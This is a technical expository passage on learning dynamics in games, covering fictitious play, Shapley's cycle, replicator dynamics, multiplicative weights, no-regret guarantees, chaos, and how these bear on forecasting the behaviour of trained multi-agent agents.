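The agents cycle through the four cells of the payoff table, staying in the first for one round and in each later one for one round longer than the last. After 5,050 rounds, Row has played Heads 51 percent of the time and Column exactly 50 percent. These frequencies are close to the equilibrium, even though the agents have played the same pair of actions in each of the last 100 rounds.

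Each agent's estimate approaches one half. This matches the long-run frequencies but is badly wrong about any particular round, because the rule and the history determine the other agent's next move. An observer who knew both could take Row's or Column's place and win every round.

### Where the frequencies settle

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) states her theorem in terms of exploitability, which falls to zero for the two average strategies.

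The error can fall extremely slowly. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error after *t* rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*t*. Daskalakis and Pan disproved this with a zero-sum game in which the row player earns 1 for choosing the same one of *n* actions as its opponent and 0 otherwise. Under some ways of breaking ties, the error shrinks only in proportion to *t*^(−1/*n*). With ten actions, and ignoring constants, reducing the error to a tenth would take about ten billion rounds.

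The frequencies also settle in potential games, as Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1996. These games have a single score that rises whenever an agent gains by switching its own action, as happens when all agents share one reward. In *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, Berger (2003) proved that the frequencies settle in two-player games where one agent has only two actions. The proof applies when the agents update in continuous time and no agent has two actions that earn it the same reward against the same opposing action. It maps the agents' beliefs onto a rectangle in which paths cannot cross. A path that failed to settle would therefore have to approach a closed loop, and Berger uses similar triangles to show that no such loop exists.

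Berger's result covers the asymmetric version of matching pennies. If Row earns 4 at Top-Left, 2 at Bottom-Right and 1 in the other two cells (the case *k* = 4), then under fictitious play the frequency of Top approaches one half and that of Left approaches one quarter, as the equilibrium model predicts. Play again consists of predictable runs that grow longer.

If the agents reach a pure-strategy equilibrium in which each would lose by changing its action alone, they stay there. But agents whose action frequencies match a mixed equilibrium may not earn its payoffs. Vidal gives an example in which two agents do well only when their actions differ. If both start with counts of 1 for A and 1.5 for B, both expect B and play A. Then both expect A and play B, and they continue to alternate. Each plays A half the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, but they always choose the same action and earn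 the worst payoff in the game. Multiplying their frequencies, as if they chose independently, would predict success in half of the rounds.

Fictitious play fails to converge in some games where the agents' interests largely agree. Foster and Young give examples in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games* and show that agents do better in the long run if they eventually forget old actions and occasionally act at random.

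### Shapley's game

Researchers once conjectured that the frequencies would settle in every game. Lloyd Shapley refuted this in 1964 with a family of two-player games in which each player has three actions. The following table shows one of these games, with Row's payoff listed first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **Middle** | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
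| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Both players want to avoid the three cells where neither gets anything, but in each of the other six, one player gets 2 and the other would do better by switching actions. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action a third of the time and earns an average of 1.

Suppose the agents begin at Top-Left, with no assumed counts of earlier play, and keep their current action when actions tie. Column does better at Right, so it moves there. Row eventually responds with Bottom, Column then responds with Centre, and play continues in a cycle of six cells.

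| Outcome | Rounds | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| Top-Left | 1 | 1 |
| Top-Right | 2–4 | 3 |
| Bottom-Right | 5–13 | 9 |
| Bottom-Centre | 14–37 | 24 |
| Middle-Centre | 38–100 | 63 |
| Middle-Left | 101–262 | 162 |
| Top-Left | 263–676 | 414 |

The runs lengthen because an agent has to outweigh its whole history before it switches. During Top-Right, for instance, Bottom gains one point per round on Top in Row's running totals. It has to make up a lead of two points for each round of the preceding run and one for each round of the two runs before that. Apart from a few rounds of overshoot, the length *r* of the *n*th run is therefore

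*r*ₙ = 2*r*ₙ₋₁ + *r*ₙ₋₂ + *r*ₙ₋₃

and each run ends up about 2.55 times as long as the last. In matching pennies each run is longer by only one round, so any single run becomes negligible beside the history. Here the latest run always makes up about 61 percent of the history, and the frequencies never stop swinging. Column has played Left in 1 percent of rounds after round 100 and in 85 percent after round 676.

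Row calculates correctly but wrongly assumes that Column's past actions are draws from fixed odds. At round 101 Row gives Left a probability of 1 percent, and Column then plays Left for 576 rounds. Row takes 162 of those rounds to change its action, and earns 1 in each when it could have earned 2 by playing Top. Column makes the same mistake about Row. A cruder predictor that expected Column to repeat its last action would have been wrong only three times in the first 676 rounds.

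The agents nonetheless earn more than they would at equilibrium. Together they earn 3 per round, compared with an average of 2 if both randomised.

James Jordan found an even smaller example in 1993, with three players who each choose Heads or Tails. Player 1 wants to match player 2, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 1. At the only equilibrium, each player chooses Heads or Tails with equal probability. Starting from Heads-Heads-Heads, player 3 switches, then player 2, then player 1, leaving all three on Tails, and three more switches bring them back. Exactly one player is dissatisfied at each of the six outcomes in this cycle. Under fictitious play, each run of one outcome eventually lasts about as long as the previous two runs combined, so the lengths grow by a factor of about 1.62, the golden ratio. If a satisfied player earns 1 and a dissatisfied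 player earns 0, the players average two thirds on the cycle and one half at equilibrium.

### Testing whether a cycle is stable

Shapley and Jordan each analysed a particular game. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a general method for deciding whether agents can get caught in a given cycle.

In a preference graph, each node is a combination of pure strategies, such as Top-Left. An arrow joins two nodes that differ in only one player's action and points to the one that player prefers. In the continuous version of fictitious play, called best-response dynamics, play can change only along these arrows, so a repeating pattern must follow a closed walk in the graph.

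To test a walk, write down for every agent and every action the total that the action would have earned so far. Fictitious play always picks the action with the highest total. While the agents stay at an outcome *p*, the totals grow at constant rates, so the moment of the next switch depends linearly on them. If some agent switches from action *s* to action *s′*, the totals at that moment are the old totals multiplied by

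*M* = *I* + *u*(*p*) *c*ᵀ

where *I* is the identity matrix and *u*(*p*) lists what each action earns per unit of time at *p*. The vector *c* has the entry 1/*W* for *s*, −1/*W* for *s′* and zeros elsewhere, where *W* is what the agent gains by switching. Multiplying these matrices together, one for each arrow, gives the effect of a whole lap.

If the cycle is stable, the lap matrix has a real eigenvalue above 1 that is larger in magnitude than all the others. Each lap lasts that many times as long as the one before. The test also checks that the matching eigenvector describes totals from which the agents go through the walk in the right order and spend some time at every outcome. The matrix has only as many rows as the agents have actions in total, so the computation takes polynomial time.

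| Game | Outcomes in the cycle | Growth per run | Growth per lap | Frequencies settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Shapley's own numbers (payoffs of 0 and 1) | 6 | 1.47 | 9.9 | No |
| Jordan's game | 6 | 1.62 | 17.9 | No |
| Shapley's game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2 | 6 | 2.55 | 273 | No |

Cycles of four outcomes are a special case, involving only two players with two actions each. Agents can follow such a cycle indefinitely if and only if it uses exactly the actions of a Nash equilibrium, and their frequencies then converge to that equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou do not count these cycles as stable, because the agents' path always depends on where they started.

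In some games, a forecaster can show that a cycle is stable without using the matrix. A sink equilibrium is a set of outcomes that are all reachable from one another along the arrows, with no arrow leading out. If a sink equilibrium is a single cycle of more than four outcomes, the cycle is stable. In Shapley's game, each of the six outcomes with a nonzero payoff has exactly one outgoing arrow, which leads to the next outcome in the cycle. Each of the three outcomes where neither player gets anything has four outgoing arrows, all leading into the cycle. The condition therefore holds in Shapley's game, and it also holds in Jordan's game. It depends only on the order of each player's payoffs, so a forecaster can apply it without knowing the exact rewards.

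The researchers also prove that a cycle is stable under best-response dynamics exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, a gradual process in which actions that earn more than average become more common. Under the replicator dynamic, agents smoothly favour actions with higher totals instead of always choosing the highest. On a stable cycle, the totals and the gaps between them grow with every lap. Once the gaps are large, these agents choose the leading action almost every time, so the two processes follow nearly the same path. A forecaster who finds a stable cycle therefore doesn't need to know which of the two rules the agents use.

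The method tests a cycle that someone has already proposed. It is still unknown how hard it is to find a stable cycle or to show that a game has none. With three or more actions per player, fictitious play can be chaotic, in which case there may be no such cycle.

The theory also assumes continuous time, in which two agents almost never switch at the same instant, although they can in a game with separate rounds. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, found that fictitious play reached the equilibrium about a third of the time in a representative game of Shapley's family when the players started with random mixed strategies.

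The payoff table above suggests why. If each agent's starting guess counts as one observation, a random start has a one-in-three chance of putting the pair in one of the three cells where both earn 0. Both agents then switch actions every round, cycling from Top-Centre to Middle-Right to Bottom-Left, and never leave those cells. Each plays every action a third of the time, as in equilibrium, but both earn 0 every round, the worst possible outcome in this game, instead of averaging 1.

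### Randomising the response

In smoothed fictitious play, each agent still counts its opponents' past actions, but it randomizes its response instead of always playing the best one. In a common version, the response probabilities are those that maximize expected payoff plus an entropy bonus of weight τ, so if the agents' strategies converge, they converge to a quantal response equilibrium.

The change removes the abrupt switches. In matching pennies, an agent in Row's position that expects its opponent to play Heads 45 percent of the time always plays Tails under the original rule. With τ = 0.5, it plays Heads 40 percent of the time, and as its estimate approaches one half, so does its probability of playing Heads. The agents now actually randomise, so an observer who knows the rule can no longer win every round.

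In games like Shapley's, the outcome depends on how randomly the agents choose. For the version with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, approximating the smoothed rule by linear equations near the equilibrium gives a threshold of τ = 0.5. Small departures from equilibrium die out above this threshold but grow below it, so play spirals away. Developers commonly reduce the entropy bonus late in training, which could therefore cause a system that would have settled to cycle instead.

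### Forecasting with the average of the cycle

Agents that cycle may still have predictable average behaviour, but only if they discount old experience. Under the original rule, each cycle lasts longer than all the earlier ones, so the average never settles. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) studies agents that give each round slightly less weight than the round after it. Their beliefs approach the same cycle as under the original rule but move around it at a steady speed, so their average play converges. Neural networks trained with a constant learning rate also gradually lose the effect of old experience, so this case is probably more relevant to them.

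Beliefs follow a closed path called a Shapley polygon, and the proposed forecast is the time average of this polygon, or TASP. Benaïm and colleagues prove their result for a single large population whose members meet at random to play generalised rock-paper-scissors. When such a game has three actions, its equilibrium is unstable if the product of the three losses, measured from the payoff for a tie, exceeds the product of the three gains.

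In one such game, gains of 12, 12 and 6 face losses of 60, 60 and 30. Its equilibrium is 25 percent Rock, 25 percent Paper and 50 percent Scissors. The Shapley polygon is a triangle with these corners:

- 69.4% Rock, 2.8% Paper, 27.8% Scissors
- 15.6% Rock, 78.1% Paper, 6.3% Scissors
- 1.8% Rock, 8.9% Paper, 89.3% Scissors

Along each side, everyone plays one action, and its share *x* in the agents' beliefs rises towards 1. Crossing a side takes ln[(1 − *x* at the start)/(1 − *x* at the end)] units of time. Everyone plays Paper from the first corner to the second, which takes ln(0.972/0.219) = 1.49 units. The Scissors side takes 2.17 and the Rock side 1.17. Dividing each time by the total gives the TASP, which is 24 percent Rock, 31 percent Paper and 45 percent Scissors.

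This is close enough to the equilibrium that average play could easily hide the cycling. In Shapley's two-player game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, the cycle and the equilibrium give the same forecast of a third for each action, so only the pairs of actions distinguish them. Agents on the cycle never reach the three cells where both get 0, whereas agents randomising independently would reach them a third of the time.

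### Experiments with people

The experiments on this forecast used human subjects, so they bear only indirectly on trained networks. *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2010) used games in which the equilibrium and TASP forecasts differ sharply. The two games add a fourth action, called Dumb, to rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium, people would choose Dumb half the time in both games, but in the unstable game the TASP gives it no weight.

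Groups of 12 people played 80 rounds with randomly changing partners. With high stakes, they chose Dumb 26 percent of the time in the unstable game and 38 percent in the stable one. With low stakes, the figures were 37 and 42 percent. Stability evidently affected how often people chose Dumb, which neither Nash equilibrium nor quantal response equilibrium predicts, but Dumb never came close to disappearing. The subjects may have responded too weakly to payoffs. Cycling in the unstable game requires a sensitivity (1/τ) of about 0.17, and all the estimates were far below that.

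In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) made the payoffs much easier to see. Eight people at a time adjusted their strategies on a coloured map that showed what each mixture would currently earn. The researchers used the unstable game worked out above and a stable game with the same equilibrium, made by exchanging the gains and losses.

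| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, both games | 25% | 25% | 50% | 48 |
| TASP, unstable game | 24% | 31% | 45% | 51.1 |
| Unstable game, instant adjustment | 25% | 32% | 44% | 49.8 |
| Unstable game, slow adjustment | 23% | 28% | 49% | 49.1 |
| Unstable game, separate rounds, pure strategies | 21% | 34% | 46% | 50.7 |
| Stable game, slow adjustment | 24% | 27% | 50% | 48.0 |
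| Stable game, separate rounds, pure strategies | 25% | 32% | 43% | 47.6 |

This time the cycles were clear. With slow adjustment, the population completed about ten cycles in three minutes, and it cycled in the opposite direction when the researchers reversed the order of the winning moves. Statistical tests rejected the equilibrium frequencies in all five versions of the unstable games and rejected the TASP in two of them.

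The average frequencies are weaker evidence for the TASP than those tests suggest, because people also chose too much Paper in the stable game, where no lasting cycle should exist to explain it. The reversed game is stronger evidence. The TASP predicts too much Rock there instead, and people chose Rock 30 percent of the time and Paper 24 percent.

The cycles were smaller than the Shapley triangle in every version, as expected if people respond with some randomness. Smaller cycles also persisted in the stable game, where in theory they should die out. This may be because people adjusted in large steps, which can keep a cycle going even around a stable equilibrium.

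The same researchers later studied a market in which sellers set prices and the only equilibrium spreads those prices over a range. In *An Experimental Investigation of Price Dispersion and Cycles*, they report that prices were close to the equilibrium distribution where learning theory predicts it is stable, and higher than the equilibrium predicts where the theory predicts it is unstable.

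## Forecasting agents that learn from reward alone

Fictitious play uses a record of the opponent's past actions, which most reinforcement learning algorithms don't keep. A Q-learning agent stores an estimate of the reward from each of its own actions, and a policy-gradient agent adjusts its action probabilities to increase its reward. Neither holds a prediction about the opponent, so these agents cannot literally be predicting each other. They might still come to behave as if they predicted each other correctly.

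### From single updates to the replicator equation

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller, who studied learning in the 1950s, proposed a family of rules simple enough to analyse by hand. In one version, rewards lie between 0 and 1. After taking action *a* and receiving reward *r*, the agent updates its probabilities as follows:

*x*_a ← *x*_a + η*r*(1 − *x*_a), and *x*_b ← *x*_b − η*r* *x*_b for every other action *b*

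Here η is the step size. With η = 0.1, an agent that shows Heads 60 percent of the time moves to 64 percent after a reward of 1 for Heads, and to 54 percent after a reward of 1 for Tails.

The average change in *x*_a comes from two cases. Write *u*_a for the expected reward of action *a* against the opponent's current policy.

1. With probability *x*_a the agent takes *a*, which raises *x*_a by η*u*_a(1 − *x*_a) on average.
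2. With probability *x*_b it takes some other action *b*, which lowers *x*_a by η*u*_b*x*_a on average.
3. Weighting the cases by their probabilities and adding them gives η*x*_a(*u*_a − *ū*), where *ū* is the agent's average reward over all its actions.
4. When η is tiny, the agent makes many updates before its policy moves noticeably, so the luck in individual rewards averages out. The path then approaches a solution of

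d*x*_a/d*t* = *x*_a(*u*_a − *ū*)

where one unit of time is 1/η updates. This is the replicator equation, originally a model of biological evolution. Börgers and Sarin (1997), in *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics*, established this limit and gave conditions for it. When the conditions fail, a second effect called probability matching also enters.

Multiplicative weights also leads to the replicator equation in the limit of small steps. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η*u*_a) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Gradient ascent on the expected reward leads to a similar equation, which differs only in how strongly it weights each action.

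Q-learning agents commonly choose actions with probability proportional to exp(*Q*_a/τ), where *Q*_a is the estimated reward and τ is a temperature that controls exploration. Apart from a constant factor in speed, their policies follow

d*x*_a/d*t* = *x*_a[*u*_a − *ū* − τ(ln *x*_a − Σ_b *x*_b ln *x*_b)]

The extra term raises the probability of rare actions. The probabilities stop changing when *u*_a − τ ln *x*_a is the same for every action, which is the condition for a quantal response equilibrium.

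*A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* (2026) lists the steps that lead from Q-learning to the plain replicator equation: assuming continuous time and very little experimentation, and replacing random quantities with their averages. A real Q-learning agent also updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken, so its estimates for rare actions become outdated. The equation above describes a corrected version that updates the estimates for all actions at the same rate. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to games with many states, for agents trained with an entropy bonus.

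### Orbits in matching pennies

Let *x* be Row's probability of Heads and *y* be Column's. Heads earns Row 2*y* − 1 and Tails earns 1 − 2*y*, so the replicator equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(4*y* − 2)

d*y*/d*t* = −*y*(1 − *y*)(4*x* − 2)

The product *x*(1 − *x*)*y*(1 − *y*) stays constant. Its logarithm is the sum of a Row part, ln[*x*(1 − *x*)], which changes at the rate (1 − 2*x*)(4*y* − 2), and a Column part, ln[*y*(1 − *y*)], which changes at the rate −(1 − 2*y*)(4*x* − 2). These rates always add up to zero.

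The product is largest, at 1/16, when both agents play Heads 50 percent of the time. Every smaller positive value corresponds to a closed loop around that point. If Row starts at 80 percent Heads and Column at 50 percent, the product is 0.04, and the agents repeat the following loop forever.

| Stage | Row shows Heads | Column shows Heads | Row's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
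| 2 | 72% | 28% | −0.2 |
| 3 | 50% | 20% | 0 |
| 4 | 28% | 28% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| 6 | 28% | 72% | −0.2 |
| 7 | 50% | 80% | 0 |
| 8 | 72% | 72% | 0.2 |

Averaged over a lap, the players' probabilities and rewards equal their equilibrium values. The quantity ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)] changes at the rate 4*y* − 2 and returns to its starting value after each lap, so 4*y* − 2 averages zero and Column's average probability of Heads is one half. The same argument shows that Row's is also one half. Row's average reward is zero because ln[*x*(1 − *x*)] changes at −2 times that reward and also returns to its starting value.

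The equilibrium model therefore correctly predicts the average policies but not the policy at any given moment. If the developers stop training and deploy the last version of Row, it will show Heads between 20 and 80 percent of the time, depending on when they stopped. NashConv for the current pair of policies never falls below 0.6 on this loop, although it is zero for the pair of averages.

Changing the payoffs or the learning rule changes the shape of the loop. In the asymmetric game with *k* = 4, *p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)³ stays constant, and the probability of Top averages one half and that of Left one quarter. In matching pennies, small-step gradient ascent on the probabilities follows circles until a probability reaches 0 or 1. Gradient ascent on the parameters of a softmax policy, which is closer to how a neural network learns, keeps 1/[*x*(1 − *x*)] + 1/[*y*(1 − *y*)] constant.

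In larger zero-sum games with an equilibrium that uses every action, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of distance from that equilibrium, also stays constant under the replicator equation. The path may not form a closed loop, but it almost always returns repeatedly to points arbitrarily close to its start, a property called Poincaré recurrence.

### Why finite steps spiral outward

Real agents take steps of finite size. Describe each policy by its log-odds, *X* = ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)] and *Y* = ln[*y*/(1 − *y*)]. One round of multiplicative weights is then

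*X* ← *X* + η(4*y* − 2), *Y* ← *Y* − η(4*x* − 2)

On a graph of *X* against *Y*, the loops are convex curves, and each update is a straight step along the tangent to the current loop. The tangent touches the loop only where the step starts and lies outside it everywhere else. So every update lands on a larger loop, however small η is, unless the agents start exactly at equilibrium.

Near the equilibrium, each update multiplies the distance from it by √(1 + η²), where η is the step size, so the distance doubles after about 1.39/η² updates. This is 139 updates at η = 0.1, about 13,900 at η = 0.01 and about 1.4 million at η = 0.001. A slow outward spiral can therefore look like a stable orbit in a short run with a small step size.

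Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that multiplicative weights moves away from equilibrium and towards the boundary, where some actions have probability zero, in every zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the actions. The result survives different step sizes for the two agents, some decreasing step sizes, related algorithms such as gradient descent, and networks of many agents playing zero-sum games in pairs. In *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, Cheung (2018) found the same drift for any constant step size. Shrinking the step therefore delays the problem without necessarily removing it. (Some modified updates do settle, including the optimistic ones in the next section.)

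*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) found that when agents learn from sampled actions instead of each other's exact probabilities, actual play also concentrates around deterministic policies. This is nearly the opposite of the equilibrium in matching pennies, where each player chooses heads or tails with equal probability.

Exploration counteracts this by pulling the policies towards uniform play. A Q-learning agent with learning rate α and temperature τ changes its log-odds with an effective step size of α/τ. In a linear approximation of the corrected version near half-half, the policies spiral inward if τ exceeds √(α/(2 − α)) and outward if it is smaller. With α = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.23. Lowering the temperature during training therefore destabilises the agents both by weakening the pull towards uniform play and by enlarging the steps.

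### What no-regret learning guarantees

An agent's regret is what its best single fixed action would have earned minus what the agent earned. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero, whatever the other agents do.

The replicator equation gives a short proof of this property. Dividing the equation by *x*_a shows that ln *x*_a changes at the rate *u*_a − *ū*, which is the rate at which regret towards action *a* accumulates. Total regret towards *a* is therefore the final value of ln *x*_a minus its initial value. Since no probability can exceed 1, an agent that starts with *n* equally likely actions never has total regret above ln *n*.

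With *n* actions, a finite step size η and rewards between 0 and 1, multiplicative weights has regret of at most (ln *n*)/η + η*T*/8 after *T* rounds. Choosing η to suit *T* reduces this bound to √(*T* ln *n*/2). Both bounds apply when the agent learns what every action would have earned. An agent that sees only the reward of its chosen action has to estimate the others, which makes the bound larger, but with suitable algorithms regret still grows only in proportion to √*T*.

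In a two-player zero-sum game, low regret brings the average policies close to equilibrium:

1. Suppose Row earns *v* per round on average and has an average regret of ε₁. Its best fixed action would then have earned *v* + ε₁. This is also what a best response earns against Column's average policy.
2. If Column's average regret is ε₂, a best response to Row's average policy earns −*v* + ε₂.
3. The two best responses together earn ε₁ + ε₂, while the average policies, playing each other, together earn zero.
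4. The total gain available from switching, which is NashConv, is therefore exactly ε₁ + ε₂.

For 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, the best choice of η is about 0.012. Each agent's average regret is then at most 0.012, so NashConv for the average policies is at most 0.024. But this bound doesn't apply to the latest policies, which may be spiralling away from equilibrium. Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that under gradient descent with a fixed step size, in zero-sum games with two actions per agent, average regret vanishes while the policies diverge from equilibrium.

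In general-sum games, step 3 fails because the payoffs no longer cancel. If all the agents have vanishing regret, the frequencies of the action combinations they play still approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, though they may keep changing within that set without converging to one equilibrium. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution over combinations of actions such that no agent would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept to the distribution.

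This is a much weaker prediction than a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two agents playing rock-paper-scissors always choose the same move, and use each move a third of the time. Both earn zero, and any fixed move would have earned zero on average, so neither has any regret. Yet an agent that knew its own next move would also know its opponent's, and could win every round by switching to the move that beats it.

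Correlated equilibrium is stricter and rules this out, because it requires that an agent still gain nothing by switching actions after learning which action the distribution assigns to it. Garrido-Merchán warns that researchers often say no-regret self-play reaches correlated equilibria, when minimizing ordinary regret guarantees only coarse correlated equilibria.

The coarse conditions are linear, so a forecaster can still use a linear program to find the highest and lowest values they allow for any average quantity. In Shapley's game with payoffs of 0, 1 and 2, each agent must earn an average of at least 1, and their combined average must be between 2, as in the equilibrium, and 3, as in the six-outcome cycle. The conditions rule out agents repeatedly landing in the cells where both get 0, because any fixed action would have earned 1 on average.

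The forecast is sharper in the prisoner's dilemma, where no-regret agents must stop cooperating almost entirely. An agent's payoff from cooperating in a round is at least 1 lower than from defecting, so the share of rounds in which it cooperates can't exceed its average regret. But regret is calculated as if the opponent would have acted the same way whatever the agent did. If two agents cooperate forever because each would punish a defection, each has a regret of 2 per round, even though neither could do better by defecting. For agents that react to past rounds, such as pricing algorithms that see a rival's last price, low regret doesn't reliably indicate good play, and high regret doesn't show that an agent has failed to learn.

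### Chaos in rock-paper-scissors

Orbits in matching pennies are easy to extrapolate, but orbits in games with three actions are not always. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) applied the replicator equation to a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one agent gains ε from a tie and the other loses ε. The game is still zero-sum, and in its only equilibrium both agents still play each move a third of the time.

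At ε = 0, their simulations produced only regular paths. At ε = 0.25 and 0.5, some starting policies led to chaos, in which tiny differences between two paths grow exponentially on average. The researchers measured this growth rate, the Lyapunov exponent, for several starting policies in which Row played Rock half the time and Paper 1 to 5 percent of the time.

| Row's initial probability of Paper | Growth rate, ε = 0 | Growth rate, ε = 0.25 | Growth rate, ε = 0.5 |
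|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.062 |
| 2% | 0.001 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 3% | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.028 |
| 4% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

(The true values at ε = 0 are all exactly zero, so 0.001 indicates the size of the numerical error.)

At a growth rate of 0.049, an error becomes ten times as large every 47 units of time. A forecaster who knows the initial policy to six decimal places instead of three can therefore predict only about 140 units further ahead, so collecting more data brings quickly diminishing returns. Initial policies that lead to regular runs also lie very close to ones that lead to chaotic runs, so it may be impossible to tell in advance which kind a run will be.

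Each agent's long-run average reward in this game equals its equilibrium reward on both chaotic and regular paths. Average rewards can therefore be forecast even when chaos prevents forecasting the policy at update 100,000.

Sato and colleagues argue that an agent with even a crude ability to extrapolate can exploit an opponent whose learning follows a regular path, so two such agents would not stay on that path. They conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners will end up either at the equilibrium or in chaos, because neither leaves anything to exploit. If they are right, chaos would be a serious alternative to the equilibrium model even among agents that are good at prediction. However, the agents in their simulations do not extrapolate at all.

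When the agents' payoffs for a tie do not cancel, the game is no longer zero-sum. If the sum is negative, the agents approach a cycle of pure strategies and stay near each one longer on every pass. If it is positive, the time near each strategy still grows on average, but irregularly.

### How common is chaos?

Rock-paper-scissors with a modified tie could be an oddity. To find out what is typical, Galla and Farmer (2013), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random. In the simulations, each agent had 50 actions and kept a score for each, updated as

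*Q*_a ← (1 − α)*Q*_a + *u*_a

and played *a* with probability proportional to exp(β*Q*_a). The parameter α is the rate at which the agent forgets, and β controls how strongly it favours high scores. A third parameter, Γ, is the correlation between the two agents' payoffs, so Γ = −1 means a zero-sum game.

| Correlation of payoffs | Memory | Typical outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Near −1 | Short (large α) | One fixed point |
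| Near 0 | Long (small α) | Limit cycles or chaos |
| About −0.6 | Very long (α near 0) | Chaos with the most dimensions |
| Positive | Long | Many different stable fixed points |

In very large games with a given Γ, whether learning settles depends only on α/β. At a fixed point, the scores equal *u*_a/α, so the agents play *a* with probability proportional to exp(β*u*_a/α). This is a quantal response equilibrium with τ = α/β. Forgetting stabilises the agents by making them respond less sharply to payoffs.

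In the chaotic region, rewards change little for long periods and then fluctuate in bursts. An agent can play an action with a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² and later make it its main choice. Galla and Farmer note that an observer could still predict a low-dimensional pattern by finding similar moments in the past. In high dimensions, this would take far too much data.

Other work suggests that learning normally fails to settle in games with many actions or agents. *A potentialization algorithm* simulated the replicator equation in random games with ten actions per agent, and only 8.6 percent of the runs converged within 100,000 steps. In potential games made by altering the payoffs, 96.6 percent converged. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that the range of parameters in which learning settles shrinks to nothing as the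 number of agents grows. Random payoffs are an imperfect guide to games that people design, which usually have far more structure.

A forecaster can check a particular payoff table for closed loops, in which agents take turns switching to their best responses and eventually return to an earlier combination of actions. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, found that these loops predict when six well-known learning algorithms will fail to converge. Such loops dominate in games that are both complicated and competitive.

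In some games, learning cannot become chaotic, at least when agents learn in very small steps. Czechowski and Piliouras (2021), in *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets*, proved this for a class of algorithms that includes the replicator equation, in games where each agent has two actions and only one other agent affects its payoff. Jordan's three-player game meets both conditions, so its agents may cycle but cannot become chaotic.

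Large learning steps can create chaos even when the players' interests largely agree. Suppose drivers choose between two roads, each of which slows as more drivers use it. Let *x* be the share of drivers on the first road and *b* its equilibrium value. If the difference in travel time is proportional to *x* − *b*, multiplicative weights changes the log-odds of choosing the first road by −*A*(*x* − *b*) per round, where *A* combines the step size with the effect of congestion. The equilibrium is stable only while *A* is below 2/[*b*(1 − *b*)], because above that the drivers overshoot by more each round. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* reports that when travel times rise linearly with traffic, the system becomes chaotic at high enough learning rates unless the equilibrium splits traffic evenly.

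This kind of chaos is worse for the agents than the kind in rock-paper-scissors. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* shows that fixed steps can leave the drivers with large regret and longer average travel times than at equilibrium. The equilibrium model then gets the averages wrong too.

### Agents that remember earlier rounds

So far each policy has been a single set of probabilities. Many trained agents also receive the recent history as input, so they can learn a different response to each history. This might help them, because an agent with memory could detect when its opponent becomes predictable.

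Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2023), in *Learning in Multi-Memory Games Triggers Complex Dynamics Diverging from Nash Equilibrium*, studied agents that remember the last round of matching pennies. A round has four possible outcomes, so each agent learns four probabilities of playing Heads, one for each outcome. The researchers proved that the game still has only one equilibrium, in which both agents play Heads with probability one half whatever happened in the last round.

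Learning nevertheless moves away from the equilibrium. Very close to it, the probabilities for each of the four remembered outcomes follow their own small orbit, much as they would without memory. Slightly further out, the orbits begin to affect one another, and no conserved quantity keeps the agents near the equilibrium. Simulated policies drifted towards the edges, where agents choose almost deterministically, and stayed there for longer and longer, even though the learning rule was the replicator equation, which without memory would keep the agents at a constant distance from the equilibrium. The same drift appeared in games with more actions and with longer memories.

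Fujimoto and colleagues also ran the simulation twice. In the first run, both agents started with probabilities of 80 percent for every remembered outcome. In the second, one of Row's four probabilities was changed to 80.1 percent. The two runs looked alike for about 320 units of time, then separated rapidly and were completely different by about 360. They add that lengthening cycles like these generally fail to converge even on average, so a forecaster may be unable to predict the average, the one prediction that was still possible in the memoryless game.

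This drift may help explain why the Q-learning agent with a one-round memory lost nearly every round to its worst opponent in the rock-paper-scissors benchmark. Near-deterministic play would produce that result, but an agent that always takes its highest-valued action would be just as easy to exploit without the drift.

### Recognising the patterns in training logs

In a zero-sum game, average reward can be flat whether or not the agents have settled, but you can tell more by averaging over shorter windows. On the matching-pennies loop above, Row's reward rises and falls twice per lap, but by only 0.2.

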